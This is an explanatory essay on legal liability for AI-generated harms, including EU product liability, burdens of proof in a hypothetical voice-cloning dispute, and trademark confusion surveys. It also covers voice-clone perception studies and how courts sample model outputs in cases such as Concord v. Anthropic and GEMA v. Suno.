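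The list does not include copied voices or libel. The presenter's lost advertising work is a pure economic loss, meaning a loss of money that does not result from injury or property damage. The recitals exclude such losses, along with privacy infringements and discrimination, unless the victim has also suffered a listed harm. So the nurse with the low letting score could not use the directive to complain of discrimination either.

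A libel claimant faces another obstacle, because the recitals exclude information, such as media files and e-books, from the definition of a product. It is debatable whether a chatbot's answer is information in this sense or something that defective software did. The list of harms is a stronger reason to exclude libel. But if a false accusation made someone ill enough to need treatment, that harm might be on the list, and the claimant would then have to show that the answer was not just information. Otherwise national law on reputation and personality rights continues to apply, with its own burdens of proof.

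### Twenty-seven versions

EU directives do not apply directly, so each member state must write this one into its own law by 9 December 2026. Around August, Reed Smith counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with drafts, seven that had taken first steps, and five, including Spain, with no known progress.

*Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Germany's parliament has since passed its law, on 8 October, and that the government published it on 27 October. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) calls it the first comprehensive revision of German product liability since 1989. Austria had a ministry draft, but by 4 December the government had not introduced a bill.

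The national versions differ on the points that matter most to claimants without evidence. Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025) report in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* that Denmark's draft lets courts order companies to create new documents from existing information, while Finland's covers only the presentation of existing evidence and rules out fines. The lack of fines may matter little, since a company that fails to disclose faces a presumption of defect. Finland and Sweden have also worded the test of "excessive difficulties" less strictly, according to Reed Smith, and the EU's courts may have to decide whether this is allowed.

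### The proposal that the Commission withdrew

In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI liability directive for claims that depend on fault. It would have left each country to decide which harms counted. If a claimant proved that a defendant had broken a duty of care, and that this had probably influenced the AI's output, the court would have presumed that the breach caused the output. In most cases the claimant would still have had to prove the breach. The proposal would therefore have helped people who knew what the company had done wrong but could not trace its effect through the model. It would have helped the presenter less, because the presenter cannot show what the company did wrong.

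The Commission listed the proposal for withdrawal in its 2025 work programme because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", and withdrew it later that year. Stanciuc links the decision to the Commission's drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive.

On 22 October 2026, members of the European Parliament debated whether to revive the proposed AI Liability Directive. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone would hold the manufacturer liable. The comparison is weak because product liability already covers both chargers and software that burn down a house. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, thought the AI Act was enough, but the Act works through regulators and fines and gives injured people no right to compensation.

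Van Sparrentak has a better argument for a law that covers testing and development. A manufacturer can escape liability under the product directive by proving that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service. Jahangir (2026) notes in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that recent incidents have raised the question of who is responsible for harm that AI agents cause before a company releases them.

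### What California changed

California's AB 316 bars defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy, so the recipe firm could not defend itself by saying that an AI agent had picked the voice. It could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the resemblance, and judges will have to distinguish between the two arguments.

AB 316 applies to all kinds of harm, including copied voices and libel, but it does not move the burden of proof. The presenter could still lose for lack of evidence of intent, without the firm having to raise a defence.

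### One voice dispute under three rules

Suppose a state makes firms liable for deliberately imitating a broadcaster's voice, and a broadcaster sues the firm behind an app under that law. She proves that listeners mistake the app's voice for hers, and that a designer who helped to choose it used to listen to her programme. The firm has no notes on how the voice was chosen. The judge finds it equally likely that the designer steered the team towards a copy and that the resemblance was an accident.

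She has the burden of proving imitation and has not met it, so she loses.

Now suppose the same law requires the court to presume deliberate imitation if a claimant proves that the voices closely resemble each other and that someone who chose the firm's voice knew hers. The claimant has proved both, so the firm must persuade the judge that the resemblance was more likely an accident. It cannot, so she wins.

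Many American presumptions are weaker. Under the default rule in federal courts, a presumption only requires the other side to produce some evidence, and the claimant must still persuade the court. If the state's presumption worked that way, the designer could end it by testifying that he simply liked the voice. The judge would again have two equally likely accounts, and the presenter would lose.

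| What the evidence shows about the firm's choice | No presumption | Firm must offer some evidence | Firm must disprove imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond what she has proved | She loses | She wins | She wins |
| The designer says he liked the voice, and the judge still cannot decide | She loses | She loses | She wins |
| Dated notes give another reason, and the judge believes them | She loses | She loses | She loses |
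| A message asks for "someone who sounds like her" | She wins | She wins | She wins |

The presumption makes no difference when there is good evidence on either side. Legislators who want to help people in her position should therefore specify exactly what the firm has to do to rebut the presumption.

### What developers object to

Small developers have the most obvious complaint, since an honest firm that makes decisions informally, without written records, could lose to a claimant it never wronged. Suppose that a judge finds the two accounts equally likely in 100 disputes, and that 50 of the firms did copy. Without a presumption of imitation, 50 imitated broadcasters get no compensation. If every firm has to disprove imitation, 50 innocent firms pay damages, so both rules get the same number of cases wrong.

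The argument for the presumption is that firms, unlike broadcasters, can change those numbers. The presenter could not have recorded a lunch she did not attend, but the firm could have written a dated paragraph explaining why it chose the voice. If 40 of the 50 innocent firms did this and won, only 10 would pay wrongly.

Putting the burden of proof on developers works only if the paperwork is light. Januschewsky, who has built an email app with an AI coding tool and is about to test it on other people, thinks the new product liability directive matters more than the AI Act to small businesses that make their own software. The directive exempts free, open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, but has no general exemption for small companies. A manufacturer that uses a small company's software as a component can agree not to recover the cost of a claim from that company, but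 the injured person can still sue the company. The German and Slovak drafts left out the provision on these agreements, and Germany's drafters thought ordinary contract law made it unnecessary.

The German industry federation BDI warns in the Lobbyregister (2026), Germany's public register of lobbying, that the reform invites abusive claims. The presumption in the voice dispute guards against some of these claims by requiring the claimant to prove two facts before the firm has to answer.

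Companies can also write records that favor themselves. A firm that wanted to copy the presenter's voice could note that it chose the voice "for clarity", and a lawyer would probably advise it to. If 10 of the 50 copying firms did this and the judge believed them, 10 broadcasters would wrongly lose. Together with the 10 innocent firms that still kept no notes, that makes 20 mistakes instead of 50. Courts can also test a note against other evidence. For example, the presenter's lawyer could ask for the recordings of all forty candidates and play the clearest ones to the designer while he is under oath. Automatic logs and saved copies of a model are harder to slant than memos, because nobody creates them with a judge in mind.

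A presumption seems different from strict liability when the dispute is over the choice of a voice, because an innocent firm can win by keeping an ordinary record, whereas strict liability would make it pay even if it proved its innocence. Critics who say that a presumption amounts to strict liability have a much stronger objection when the defendant has to explain something that nobody can explain. The doctors and nurses in Ybarra testified and still lost. A developer that had to show why its model produced a particular sentence would be in the same position, however carefully it had kept its files. If legislators want developers to pay in those cases, they would do better to enact strict liability openly and debate what it would cost to insure.

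## How can one measure whether people are misled?

Whether the radio presenter sues for false endorsement or relies on a presumption of imitation, she has to prove something about what listeners hear. Her messages from confused listeners are some evidence, but people who aren't confused seldom write to say so, and a judge can't tell from twenty messages whether the app misled twenty people or twenty thousand. Trademark lawyers use surveys to estimate how many people are confused. For voices, there are also listening experiments and speaker-recognition software.

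### A survey about iced tea

Suppose Rosaby, the tea company, commissions a survey for its case against Rosa Bee. The researchers have to question people who might make the mistake, namely likely buyers of canned iced tea where Rosa sells it. Surveying Rosaby's own mailing list would be cheaper, but answers from people who drink only hot tea would be of little use to the court. Judges who follow the checklist in the Federal Judicial Center's *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* would check that only qualified people took part, that filter questions reduced guessing, and that there was a suitable control group.

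Trademark surveys usually follow one of two formats, each named after a court case. The Eveready format comes from a 1976 case in which Union Carbide, the maker of Eveready batteries, sued a seller of Ever-Ready lamps. The interviewer shows people only the disputed product, then asks who makes it, why they think so, and what else that company makes. Someone who has never heard of Union Carbide can still show that they confused the two brands by answering "batteries" to the last question. The Squirt format comes from a 1980 case about two soft drinks, Squirt and Quirst. The interviewer presents both brands and asks whether they come from the same company.

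The Eveready format can miss confusion about a brand that few people recall without a reminder. The Squirt format supplies the reminder, which exaggerates the confusion if shoppers would never see the two products together. Rosaby is a familiar name, so its researchers choose the Eveready format.

In an example with invented figures, researchers show 200 people a can of Rosa Bee, and 76 (38 per cent) name Rosaby or mention its tea bags. Some of the 76 are only guessing, perhaps because Rosaby is the first tea company that comes to mind. To estimate how many, the researchers show another 200 people a control, the same yellow can and hive with the name Hilltop. In this group, 28 (14 per cent) still name Rosaby. Net confusion is the difference, 24 percentage points.

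A different 400 people would have given a slightly different answer. This variation is typically √(0.38 × 0.62/200 + 0.14 × 0.86/200), or about 4.2 points. Going 1.96 times that far on either side of the 24-point difference gives a 95 per cent range of roughly 16 to 32 points. With only 50 people in each group, the range would run from about 7 to 41.

The range accounts for random sampling error but not for a badly chosen control. A control can labeled "Rosalie" might remind people of Rosaby too, which would lower net confusion. With a can of cola as the control, hardly anyone would mention a tea company, so net confusion would be higher.

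The wording of survey questions can also mislead respondents. The Lanham Act covers confusion about "affiliation" and "connection" as well as about who made a product. Tushnet (2026), in *IPSC Breakout Session 3 Trademark Confusion & Consumer Perception*, doubts that survey respondents know the legal meaning of those words. A shopper who sees Poppi Lemon-Lime and thinks of Sprite has not been deceived, but might still tell an interviewer that there is "a connection". Tushnet and two colleagues plan to teach respondents the legal meaning first and see how their answers change.

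### How much confusion is enough

No court has set a fixed percentage of people who must be confused. In 1980 the Fifth Circuit accepted a survey in which about 15 per cent were confused as strong evidence for Exxon against a car-repair business called Texon. In 1987 the Eighth Circuit upheld a ruling for the insurer Mutual of Omaha against anti-nuclear "Mutant of Omaha" T-shirts, where the figure was about 10 per cent. In 1983 the Seventh Circuit counted a figure of 7.6 per cent as evidence against Kraft, which had objected to a salad dressing called Yogowhip.

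Lawyers generally treat 25 per cent or more as strong evidence and anything below 10 per cent as a problem for the claimant. Rosaby's 24 points would therefore be good evidence, and even the bottom of its range is about as high as Exxon's figure. The comparison is loose because older surveys used control groups less often and their percentages may include guesses. The Mutual of Omaha figure counted people who thought the insurer "goes along" with the shirts. One of the professors at Tushnet's session criticised that phrase as a definition.

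Surveys can help decide court cases. *Consumer Uncertainty in Trademark Law* gives the example of Booking.com, which used a survey to help persuade the Supreme Court that its name could be a trademark. In that survey, 74.8 per cent of respondents saw the name as a brand. Justice Breyer, dissenting, thought the majority had relied on the survey too heavily. Critics have long complained that experts can design surveys to get the answer their client wants.

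Most trademark cases proceed without a survey. Of the 331 opinions from 2000 to 2004 that Beebe read, 65 discussed a survey, 34 credited it, and only 24 reached the result that the credited survey supported. Judges credited 22 of the 53 surveys from trademark owners and 12 of the 19 from defendants. Some appeals courts let judges count the lack of a survey against a wealthy trademark owner, but judges did so in only six of the opinions. These figures make it hard to argue that the presenter needs a survey to win, and a bad survey could hurt her case.

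### Surveying people about a voice

If the presenter commissions a survey anyway, the choice of listeners matters even more than it did for iced tea. The Ninth Circuit's first factor in false endorsement cases is how well the defendant's intended customers know the celebrity, according to Willamette Law Online's *Fifty-Six Hope Road Music v. A.V.E.L.A* (2015). The right listeners are therefore people who use recipe apps or might download one. Her regular audience would recognise her far more often, and a survey of her fans would mostly measure how devoted they are.

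The clips should be ordinary output from the app. If her lawyer searched through hours of recipes for the sentence that sounds most like her, or had the app read out her catchphrase, the result would be weak evidence of what users normally hear. A fairer test would draw several clips at random, all long enough for people to form an impression, and play them through a phone. The interviewer should first ask whether listeners recognise the voice, without naming anyone, and then ask whether that person recorded it or approved the app.

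The presenter is well known, so the Eveready format suits her. A voice actor like Paul Lehrman, whose name few people know, might have to use the Squirt format and play his real recordings first. That could show that people think both voices are his, but not that they think he endorses anything.

The control voice is the hardest part to get right. Willamette Law Online summarises a case in which Bob Marley's heirs sued over T-shirts with his picture and used a shirt showing a different man with dreadlocks as their control. The jury found that the disputed shirts were likely to confuse people about who had approved them, and Smith (2015) let that finding stand in *Fifty-Six Hope Road Music v. A.V.E.L.A*. The equivalent for the app would be another synthetic female voice of about the same age and accent, made with the same software and reading the same recipe. The firm's thirty-nine rejected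 candidates would be a good place to look for one.

The test and control voices should be made with the same software, because some AI voices sound more human than others. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) played short sentences to British listeners and asked whether each speaker was human or AI-generated. Listeners judged clones of real people to be human 58 per cent of the time, about as often as real recordings (62 per cent). They judged generic AI voices, which imitated nobody in particular, to be human only 41 per cent of the time. If the presenter's control voice were obviously artificial, listeners would be less likely to name any real person, and she could appear to win only because her test voice was more lifelike.

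Lavan and colleagues also found that the other voices people hear affect how they judge a voice. Listeners judged the same forty recordings of real people to be human 81 per cent of the time when the recordings were mixed with generic AI voices, but only 62 per cent of the time when they were mixed with clones. Each person in the presenter's survey should therefore hear either the app's voice or the control, not both.

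In David Greene's case, the control voice would also need the relaxed manner of public radio. If it sounded like a sports commentator, net confusion would include everyone who recognised the genre and guessed a famous name from it.

### How often people take a clone for the real speaker

*People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) reports an experiment in which 304 listeners heard pairs of clips and judged whether both came from the same person. The clones were made from the voices of 220 Americans with ElevenLabs, a commercial service. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, the typical listener answered "same" 83.3 per cent of the time. The figure was 100 per cent for two real recordings of one person and 11.1 per cent for two different people with similar voices, so the listeners were not simply answering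 "same" to everything.

In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) ran a larger experiment with the voices of 100 American public figures, 1,290 listeners and a different commercial voice generator.

| What listeners compared with a real recording | Share who answered "same person" |
|---|---:|
| Another real recording of that person | 69% |
| A clone of that person | 59% |
| A real recording of someone else of the same sex, with a similar accent and age | 26% |

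Listeners in Tang and Groh's study took clones for the original speaker less often than those in Barrington and colleagues' study, but they also made more mistakes with real recordings. They took two real recordings of one person for two people nearly a third of the time, and mistook a similar stranger for the same person about a quarter of the time. Subtracting the error rate for strangers from the rate at which clones passed as the original leaves 33 percentage points, compared with about 72 in Barrington and colleagues' study. The clips, cloning software and speakers all differed, so a claimant shouldn't use either number to estimate confusion about a particular voice. The averages also hide a lot of variation between clones. Most listeners heard a different person in 26 per cent of Tang and Groh's pairs of a clone with its original.

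Neither experiment was a confusion survey. Listeners compared two clips back to back and had been told to pay attention to who was speaking. Someone listening while cooking dinner pays less attention, which could make them easier to fool, but they also haven't just heard the presenter's real voice. And listeners who say that two clips sound like one speaker haven't said whether they think the presenter approved an app.

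### What speaker-recognition software measures

Software can compare voices without any listeners. A typical program turns each recording into a vector, a list of a few hundred numbers that describe the voice, then measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1. The program multiplies the vectors item by item, adds up the results, and divides by the product of the vectors' lengths. With only two numbers per voice, (3, 4) and (4, 3) each have length √(3² + 4²) = 5, so they would score (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) ÷ (5 × 5), or 0.96. Whoever runs the program picks a cut-off above which two recordings count as a match. Lowering it catches more true matches but also produces more false ones.

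Greene's lawyers rely on a program of this kind. According to the complaint in *Greene v. Google LLC* (2026), a forensic company compared NotebookLM's male host with recordings of Greene and reported a confidence rating of 53 to 60 per cent that Google had trained on his voice. The rating is not a probability, because the company's scale runs from −100 to 100 per cent. The company regards anything over 50 as "relatively high" evidence of a single speaker. It found little or no similarity between the AI host and other NPR presenters, which weakens the argument that the program merely detected a public-radio speaking style.

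The rating would be easier to interpret if the company had said how unrelated men with similar voices score. Barrington and colleagues used a different program to match each of their 220 speakers with the most similar other speaker, and these pairs had an average similarity of 0.6. Programs vary, so this result doesn't establish that Greene's score is ordinary. But Google's lawyers could ask the company to score a few hundred male broadcasters against the AI host, along with the actor Google says it paid. A very high score for the actor would support Google's account of where the voice came from. Even a perfect match with Greene would not establish which recordings Google used, because the score measures only how the finished voice sounds.

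The software is also better at identifying speakers than at predicting what people hear. Tang and Groh tested eleven programs against their listeners' answers. The best one agreed with the majority more often than 72 per cent of individual listeners did. But it got 12 per cent of real identities wrong, and programs with error rates below 2 per cent were no better at predicting listeners. When the researchers calibrated the programs on real recordings, all eleven overstated how alike synthetic voices would sound to people. In *Acoustic and perceptual differences between standard and accented speech* (2026), listeners rated clones of people with accents as less like the originals, while the software found no such difference after adjusting for how much each speaker's voice normally varies. A court that wants to know whether the public is confused should prefer the public's answers to the software's.

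### A hundred matches in a million

A program's match between the app's voice and the presenter's does not prove copying, though a juror might think it does. Suppose the program wrongly matches two different people only once in 10,000 comparisons. If it compared the app's voice with those of a million adults, it would match about 100 of them by mistake. Even if the firm had definitely copied one of the million, and the program was certain to match that person, they would be one of about 101 matches. With no other evidence, the chance that it was the presenter would be about 1 per cent, and lower if the firm might have copied nobody.

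Other evidence can change this completely. If a message showed that the team had planned to imitate one of three named presenters, the program would have only two wrong people to match, and the chance of it matching either would be about 1 in 5,000. A match would then be very strong evidence. The error rate also needs checking, since a rate measured on a mixed crowd will probably be too low for women of the same age and accent.

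The firm can also argue that the match arose by chance. Perhaps 5,000 people have voices famous enough to sue over. At the same error rate, a voice the firm chose innocently would have a 39 per cent chance of matching at least one of them. Whichever famous person the voice happened to match would be the one suing, so the match with the presenter is less of a coincidence than it looks. This argument is a good answer to a charge of deliberate imitation, but it doesn't help against a claim of false endorsement, where good faith is no defence.

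### Scanning brains

People don't always tell interviewers what they think, so some researchers have tried to measure how similar two things seem to people without asking them. *A New Addition to the Trademark Litigator's Tool Kit* (Bartholomew, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proposes an index of similarity between trademarks based on brain scans. The brain usually responds less strongly to something it has just seen, so a weak response to a second logo shown straight after the first indicates that the person perceives the two as alike. In a related experiment that year, members of the same team deliberately slanted some surveys towards one side and used scans to help detect the slant. Scans might be most useful as a check on an expert whom the other side accuses of loading the questions.

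Scans can't replace the survey, though. The names of Delta the airline and Delta the tap maker would look identical in a scan, but few people confuse the two companies. The brain may also respond to differences that don't affect a person's judgement. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training led listeners' brains to respond differently to AI and human voices, but the listeners still couldn't tell which was which. A company could present a scan like that as proof that two voices differ even if its customers still confused them.

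### Asking a model instead of people

A cheaper approach is to have a language model answer surveys in place of people. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 57 surveys about personal care products with 9,300 human responses. The model gave its opinion in words, which were then converted into a rating. This method achieved 90 per cent of the reliability that people show when they answer the same survey twice. Two of the nine researchers worked for Colgate-Palmolive, which would save a lot of money if the method worked.

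*What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares the accuracy of models that simulate survey respondents with that of polls of real people. A model is worth 20 respondents if it has the same average error as a poll of 20 randomly chosen people. On 961 questions from older surveys, sixteen models were worth between 6 and 23 respondents each. On new polls, conducted after the models were trained, they were worth between 7 and 49.

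For Rosaby, that would be far too few. If a model's errors behaved like a poll's, a model as informative as 23 people per can would give a range of about 0 to 48 points around the 24 points of net confusion. Adding the model's answers to those of the 400 real people would narrow the range by less than a point. Using more models barely helps, because they tend to make the same mistakes. All sixteen together were only as informative as 25 respondents. When the best model was wrong by more than five points, the second best erred in the same direction 93 per cent of the time, so agreement between two models is weak evidence that they are right.

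Bang and colleagues conclude that a model can't safely replace fieldwork on a single high-stakes question, and a trademark case usually depends on one. They tested models on opinion polls, not confusion surveys, so models might do better or worse on a survey about a can of tea. The presenter's case would be harder still, since a text-only model can't process a voice.

Simulated respondents are more promising for testing a survey before people take it. In *Synthetic surveys as early-stage analytical tools for survey work in litigation*, Weemaes, Sappenfield and Giri (2026), who work for the consultancy Brattle, suggest using them to find leading or unclear questions before paying for human answers. They don't propose showing the simulated answers to a judge. A lawyer could also misuse these tests by trying many wordings on a model and then using the one that produces the most confusion in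 the human survey.

### Recognition, confusion and loss

A listener may recognise the presenter's voice in the app without believing that she had anything to do with it. *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* (Kuch, van Lier and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies of an animated character with a cloned voice. The first used a university lecturer's voice and 17 students, and the second used the voices of two online content creators and 65 of their followers. In the second study, participants often remarked on both the likeness and its flaws. But hearing a familiar voice did little to make them see the creator's personality in the character, and it had no significant effect on trust. The stiff animation may have made the character less convincing, a problem that an app with no face wouldn't have.

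A survey can separate recognition from confusion if the interviewer asks about each in turn. These are invented results for the recipe app, with 200 listeners in each group:

| What the listener says | App's voice | Control voice | Net |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| "It reminds me of the presenter" | 52% | 18% | 34 points |
| "I think she recorded it or approved it" | 22% | 8% | 14 points |

False endorsement depends on the 14 figure, which has a 95 per cent range of about 7 to 21, though the presenter's lawyer would like to quote the 34. On these figures the presenter would have a respectable case, but it would be seriously contested.

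Neither number shows that she lost anything. The interviewer could ask whether people would have downloaded the app with a different voice, but the National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025) warns that people can be poor at predicting what they would do, especially in unfamiliar situations. If the firm ever offered different voices to different users, its sign-up figures would be better evidence.

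Her own losses may have little to do with the listeners who were fooled, since most of them would never have hired her. An advertiser might know that she isn't the voice of the app and still choose someone else because the public now associates her voice with recipes. Greene alleges this kind of loss, arguing that companies may avoid licensing his voice because people associate it with Google. To show such losses, the presenter's booking records and testimony from a few advertisers would be more useful than testing another 400 listeners.

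## How can one measure the harm done by a system whose output varies?

An advertising jingle is one fixed recording, so a judge can hear what the public heard. The recipe app is similar, because it reads every recipe in the same voice. Suppose the firm replaces that voice with a generator that makes a new one for each recipe. Most of these voices sound nothing like the radio presenter, but a few sound just like her. She can still survey listeners to find out whether a particular clip misleads people, but she also has to show how often the generator makes such clips.

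### Drawing a fair sample

She should start with requests that real users send. If she types "a warm, familiar woman from the radio" and hears her own voice, she learns little about what people hear when they type "quick dinner for two". The best source is the firm's own log, from which an expert can draw requests at random. Without the log, she could ask people who use recipe apps to write down what they would type.

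The expert then has to keep the system the same throughout the test. Developers update their products often, so the expert should record the version, the date and the settings, especially the temperature, which controls how random the outputs are. The test should also run through the app, because a direct connection to the model may bypass filters or hidden instructions that the firm has added.

The same request can produce a harmless voice on one try and the presenter's on the next, so the expert has to repeat requests. The requests also need to vary. Thirty requests repeated 100 times each give 3,000 clips but cover only thirty situations, and they could miss the imitation if it happens only when someone asks for a dessert.

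Finally, people who don't know which system made each clip should judge the clips, with some from a comparison system mixed in. Their mistakes matter a lot when the harm is rare. Suppose the generator really imitates the presenter once in 1,000 clips, and listeners wrongly hear her in one of every 100 others. Out of 3,000 clips, they would flag about 33, and only three of those would be real imitations. A second panel could check the flagged clips, and the comparison clips would show how many false alarms remain.

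### When the test finds nothing

Even if none of the 3,000 clips sounds like her, the firm cannot conclude that its generator is safe. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of 3,000 clean clips in a row would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5 per cent. A lower rate would make a clean run more likely, so the test cannot confidently rule one out.

If n sampled outputs show no harm, the true rate of harm could still, with 95 per cent confidence, be as high as about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

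| Clean samples | Highest rate the test leaves open | Harmful outputs that rate would give in ten million |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 |

The last column gives upper limits, so the real number could be zero. A claimant who has to prove harm therefore can't win by pointing to 10,000 imitations that might exist. The firm can't prove its product is harmless with 3,000 clean clips either, although a jury might well think it had tested with reasonable care. The rule also assumes that the samples are independent and resemble real use. If the harm depends on what the user asks for, n for the thirty repeated requests is closer to 30 than to 3,000.

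### Five million conversations with Claude

In *Concord v. Anthropic*, music publishers are suing over song lyrics in Claude's answers, and the two sides have spent more than a year arguing about samples. The evidence included six months of prompts and outputs, too many to search in full, so *Order Resolving Discovery Disputes* (Van Keulen, 2025) required Anthropic to produce a statistically significant sample and keep each output with its prompt. The order also barred the company from later arguing that the sample was unrepresentative.

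They then disagreed about its size. Both assumed that lyrics came up in about six of every 100,000 records. The publishers wanted 24.5 million records, according to the *Joint Discovery Submission re sampling protocol* (2025), and Anthropic offered one million. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Joint Discovery Submissions* (2025), van Keulen chose five million, using a standard formula:

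n = Z²(1 − p) ÷ (p × E²)

Here p is the expected rate, 0.00006, Z is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence, and E is the margin of error as a share of that rate. She settled on an E of about 11.3 per cent. Five million records should contain about 300 that concern lyrics, with a margin of about 34 either way. Anthropic's one million would have contained only about 60, with a margin of 25 per cent.

A sample that measures requests well can still contain few harmful outputs. If Claude's safeguards blocked nine of every ten lyric requests, the five million records would contain about 30 harmful outputs, and the margin of error on that count would be roughly 36 per cent. Van Keulen also drew half the sample from the 27 days up to 18 October 2023 and half from the five months after. To estimate a rate for the whole period, an expert would have to weight the halves by how many people were using Claude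 in each.

A protocol in *Daily News LP v. Microsoft*, part of the news publishers' litigation over ChatGPT, has since used her formula to set the size of two samples at five million rows each. OpenAI later proposed to search a sample of 20 million chats and hand over only conversations that involved the publishers. The ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that Judge Stein upheld orders to hand over all 20 million. Press Gazette reports that Magistrate Judge Wang had reasoned that chats containing copied articles bear on the publishers' claims and the remaining chats on OpenAI's defences. The conversations OpenAI offered would have shown that copying happened, but not how rare it was.

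### Outputs that the claimant provoked

Claimants often find their best examples by trying to produce them. GEMA, which collects royalties for German composers, tested Suno's music generator by entering a song's lyrics, title and a style, with no instruction about the melody. It repeated identical prompts and documented the outputs most like the originals, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026). PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty* reports 176 prompts for "Atemlos durch die Nacht", 124 for "Big in Japan", and between 4 and 14 for each of the other four songs.

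Suno argued that GEMA, as the user, was solely responsible for the results. The Munich court rejected this in July 2026 because the prompts were simple and Suno had chosen the training data and designed the model. The court also ruled out coincidence because the matches were so long and complex, and it held that repetition alone did not steer the outputs, according to Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*. The judgment is not final.

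That reasoning is sound for deciding whether the model had memorised the songs, as the judges had to. One long match can settle that, even if it took 176 attempts. But the best of 176 attempts is a poor guide to how often the model reproduces lyrics. If only one attempt was close to "Atemlos", the rate for that prompt was about 0.6 per cent. If GEMA chose one from a hundred close copies, the rate was over 50 per cent. Neither rate applies to users who never paste in a whole song's lyrics.

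A similar problem arose in the publishers' suit against Anthropic. The publishers had produced nearly 5,000 prompts and outputs that they relied on, and Anthropic wanted the failed attempts too. Judge van Keulen at first protected these as lawyers' preparation for the case, but she changed course as it became clear that the publishers would use their own tests to argue that Claude's safeguards didn't work. eDiscovery Today's *Anthropic's Requests for Production of Prompts and Outputs Granted in Part* (2026) quotes her principle that a party "supplying the numerator" has to let its opponent "discover the denominator". In December 2025 she ordered the publishers to hand over every prompt their investigators and client witnesses had tried since the suit began, along with the outputs. For tests run before the suit, the publishers only had to provide counts.

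*Split decision* (2025), a post on the AI litigation blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, supports the ruling by arguing that getting lyrics from 1 per cent of prompts is a very different finding from getting them every time. The content of the prompts also matters, since a success rate of 100 per cent proves little about ordinary users if the investigator used tricks to get round the safeguards.

Van Keulen also allowed Anthropic to ask for the same counts in about 15,000 records that Anthropic had found by searching for song titles and lyrics. The publishers objected, in Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Joint Discovery Dispute Statement Regarding the Court's October 12, 2025 Order* (2025), that these records were not a random sample and that figures from them could mislead. They were right about the statistics, because a keyword search finds examples without reliably showing how common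 they are. But the counts were useful for separating the publishers' own prompts from everyone else's.

Anthropic made that separation part of its defence. In its April 2026 request for judgment without a trial, the company argued that the publishers' own agents had prompted many of the outputs at issue, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026). Even after all this data exchange, the judge complained at a later hearing that she couldn't get clear answers about the categories of outputs, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*.

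### Justice v. Suno

Tony Justice, a country singer, sued Suno in June 2025, alleging that it had trained its model on his songs and that the model produced music substantially similar to them. He didn't have to prove intent, but he did not identify any output that sounded like one of his songs.

In its first motion to dismiss that part of the case, Suno (2025) argued that the tool "is publicly available", so anyone could use it and see what came out. Justice and his co-plaintiffs amended their complaint to add about 100 outputs that copied or resembled other people's songs, and comments by Suno's chief executive about what the model could do.

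Saylor (2026) found that sufficient in *Memorandum and Order on Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*. He held that there is "no categorical requirement" to produce the infringing work at this stage, and that a model that had copied those songs had plausibly copied the plaintiffs' songs too. He answered Suno's point about testing in a footnote, writing that whether the plaintiffs can generate an infringing output now is a separate issue from whether the tool has ever generated one.

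The forensic musicologist Brian McBrearty thinks the inference is weak. In *Another Suno Case Without a "Song B" In It* (2026), he points out that a model's training data contains "Johnny B. Goode" in countless covers, karaoke tracks and lesson videos, while an independent country record may appear only once or twice. GEMA's results support him. Its six songs were all hits, yet the number of prompts still ranged from 4 to 176.

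Saylor's ruling is still reasonable, because he decided only that the plaintiffs could look for evidence, and the best evidence is in Suno's logs. A trial would need much more, which a test and the logs could supply together. Suppose an expert entered the lyrics of one of Justice's songs 3,000 times and no output resembled it. The rate for that prompt could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. If the logs showed that 200 users had ever typed something similar, the expected number of copies would be at most 0.2, so there would probably be none. With 50,000 such users, there could be as many as 50 copies. The test alone can't distinguish these situations. The plaintiffs have also proposed a class of independent artists, and each of their songs would need the same check.

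### Rare harms and large numbers of people

A harm that occurs once in a million outputs is unlikely to affect any given user, but over ten million outputs it will almost certainly affect someone. Courts rarely had to choose between these two meanings of "likely" when every shopper saw the same label, because a label that misled few shoppers in a survey would mislead few in the shops. A generator with a huge audience can harm a large number of people even if they are a tiny share of its users.

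The choice matters most for false endorsement. If one voice in 1,000 convinces listeners that the presenter took part, a survey of typical output would find a far lower percentage of confused listeners than courts have accepted as evidence of confusion, yet ten million recipes could mislead 10,000 people. Product liability handles rare harms better. The heaters without a switch were probably defective, even though only one in 10,000 caught fire, because the total harm exceeded the cost of preventing it.

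Claimants can also choose a more sensible denominator, such as the number of answers about them. Suppose Google's AI wrongly accused Wolf River, the solar company, in one of every five answers about it, and 5,000 people asked about the company in a year. The 1,000 accusations would be a tiny share of Google's billions of answers, but someone who looked up Wolf River would have had a 20 per cent chance of reading one.

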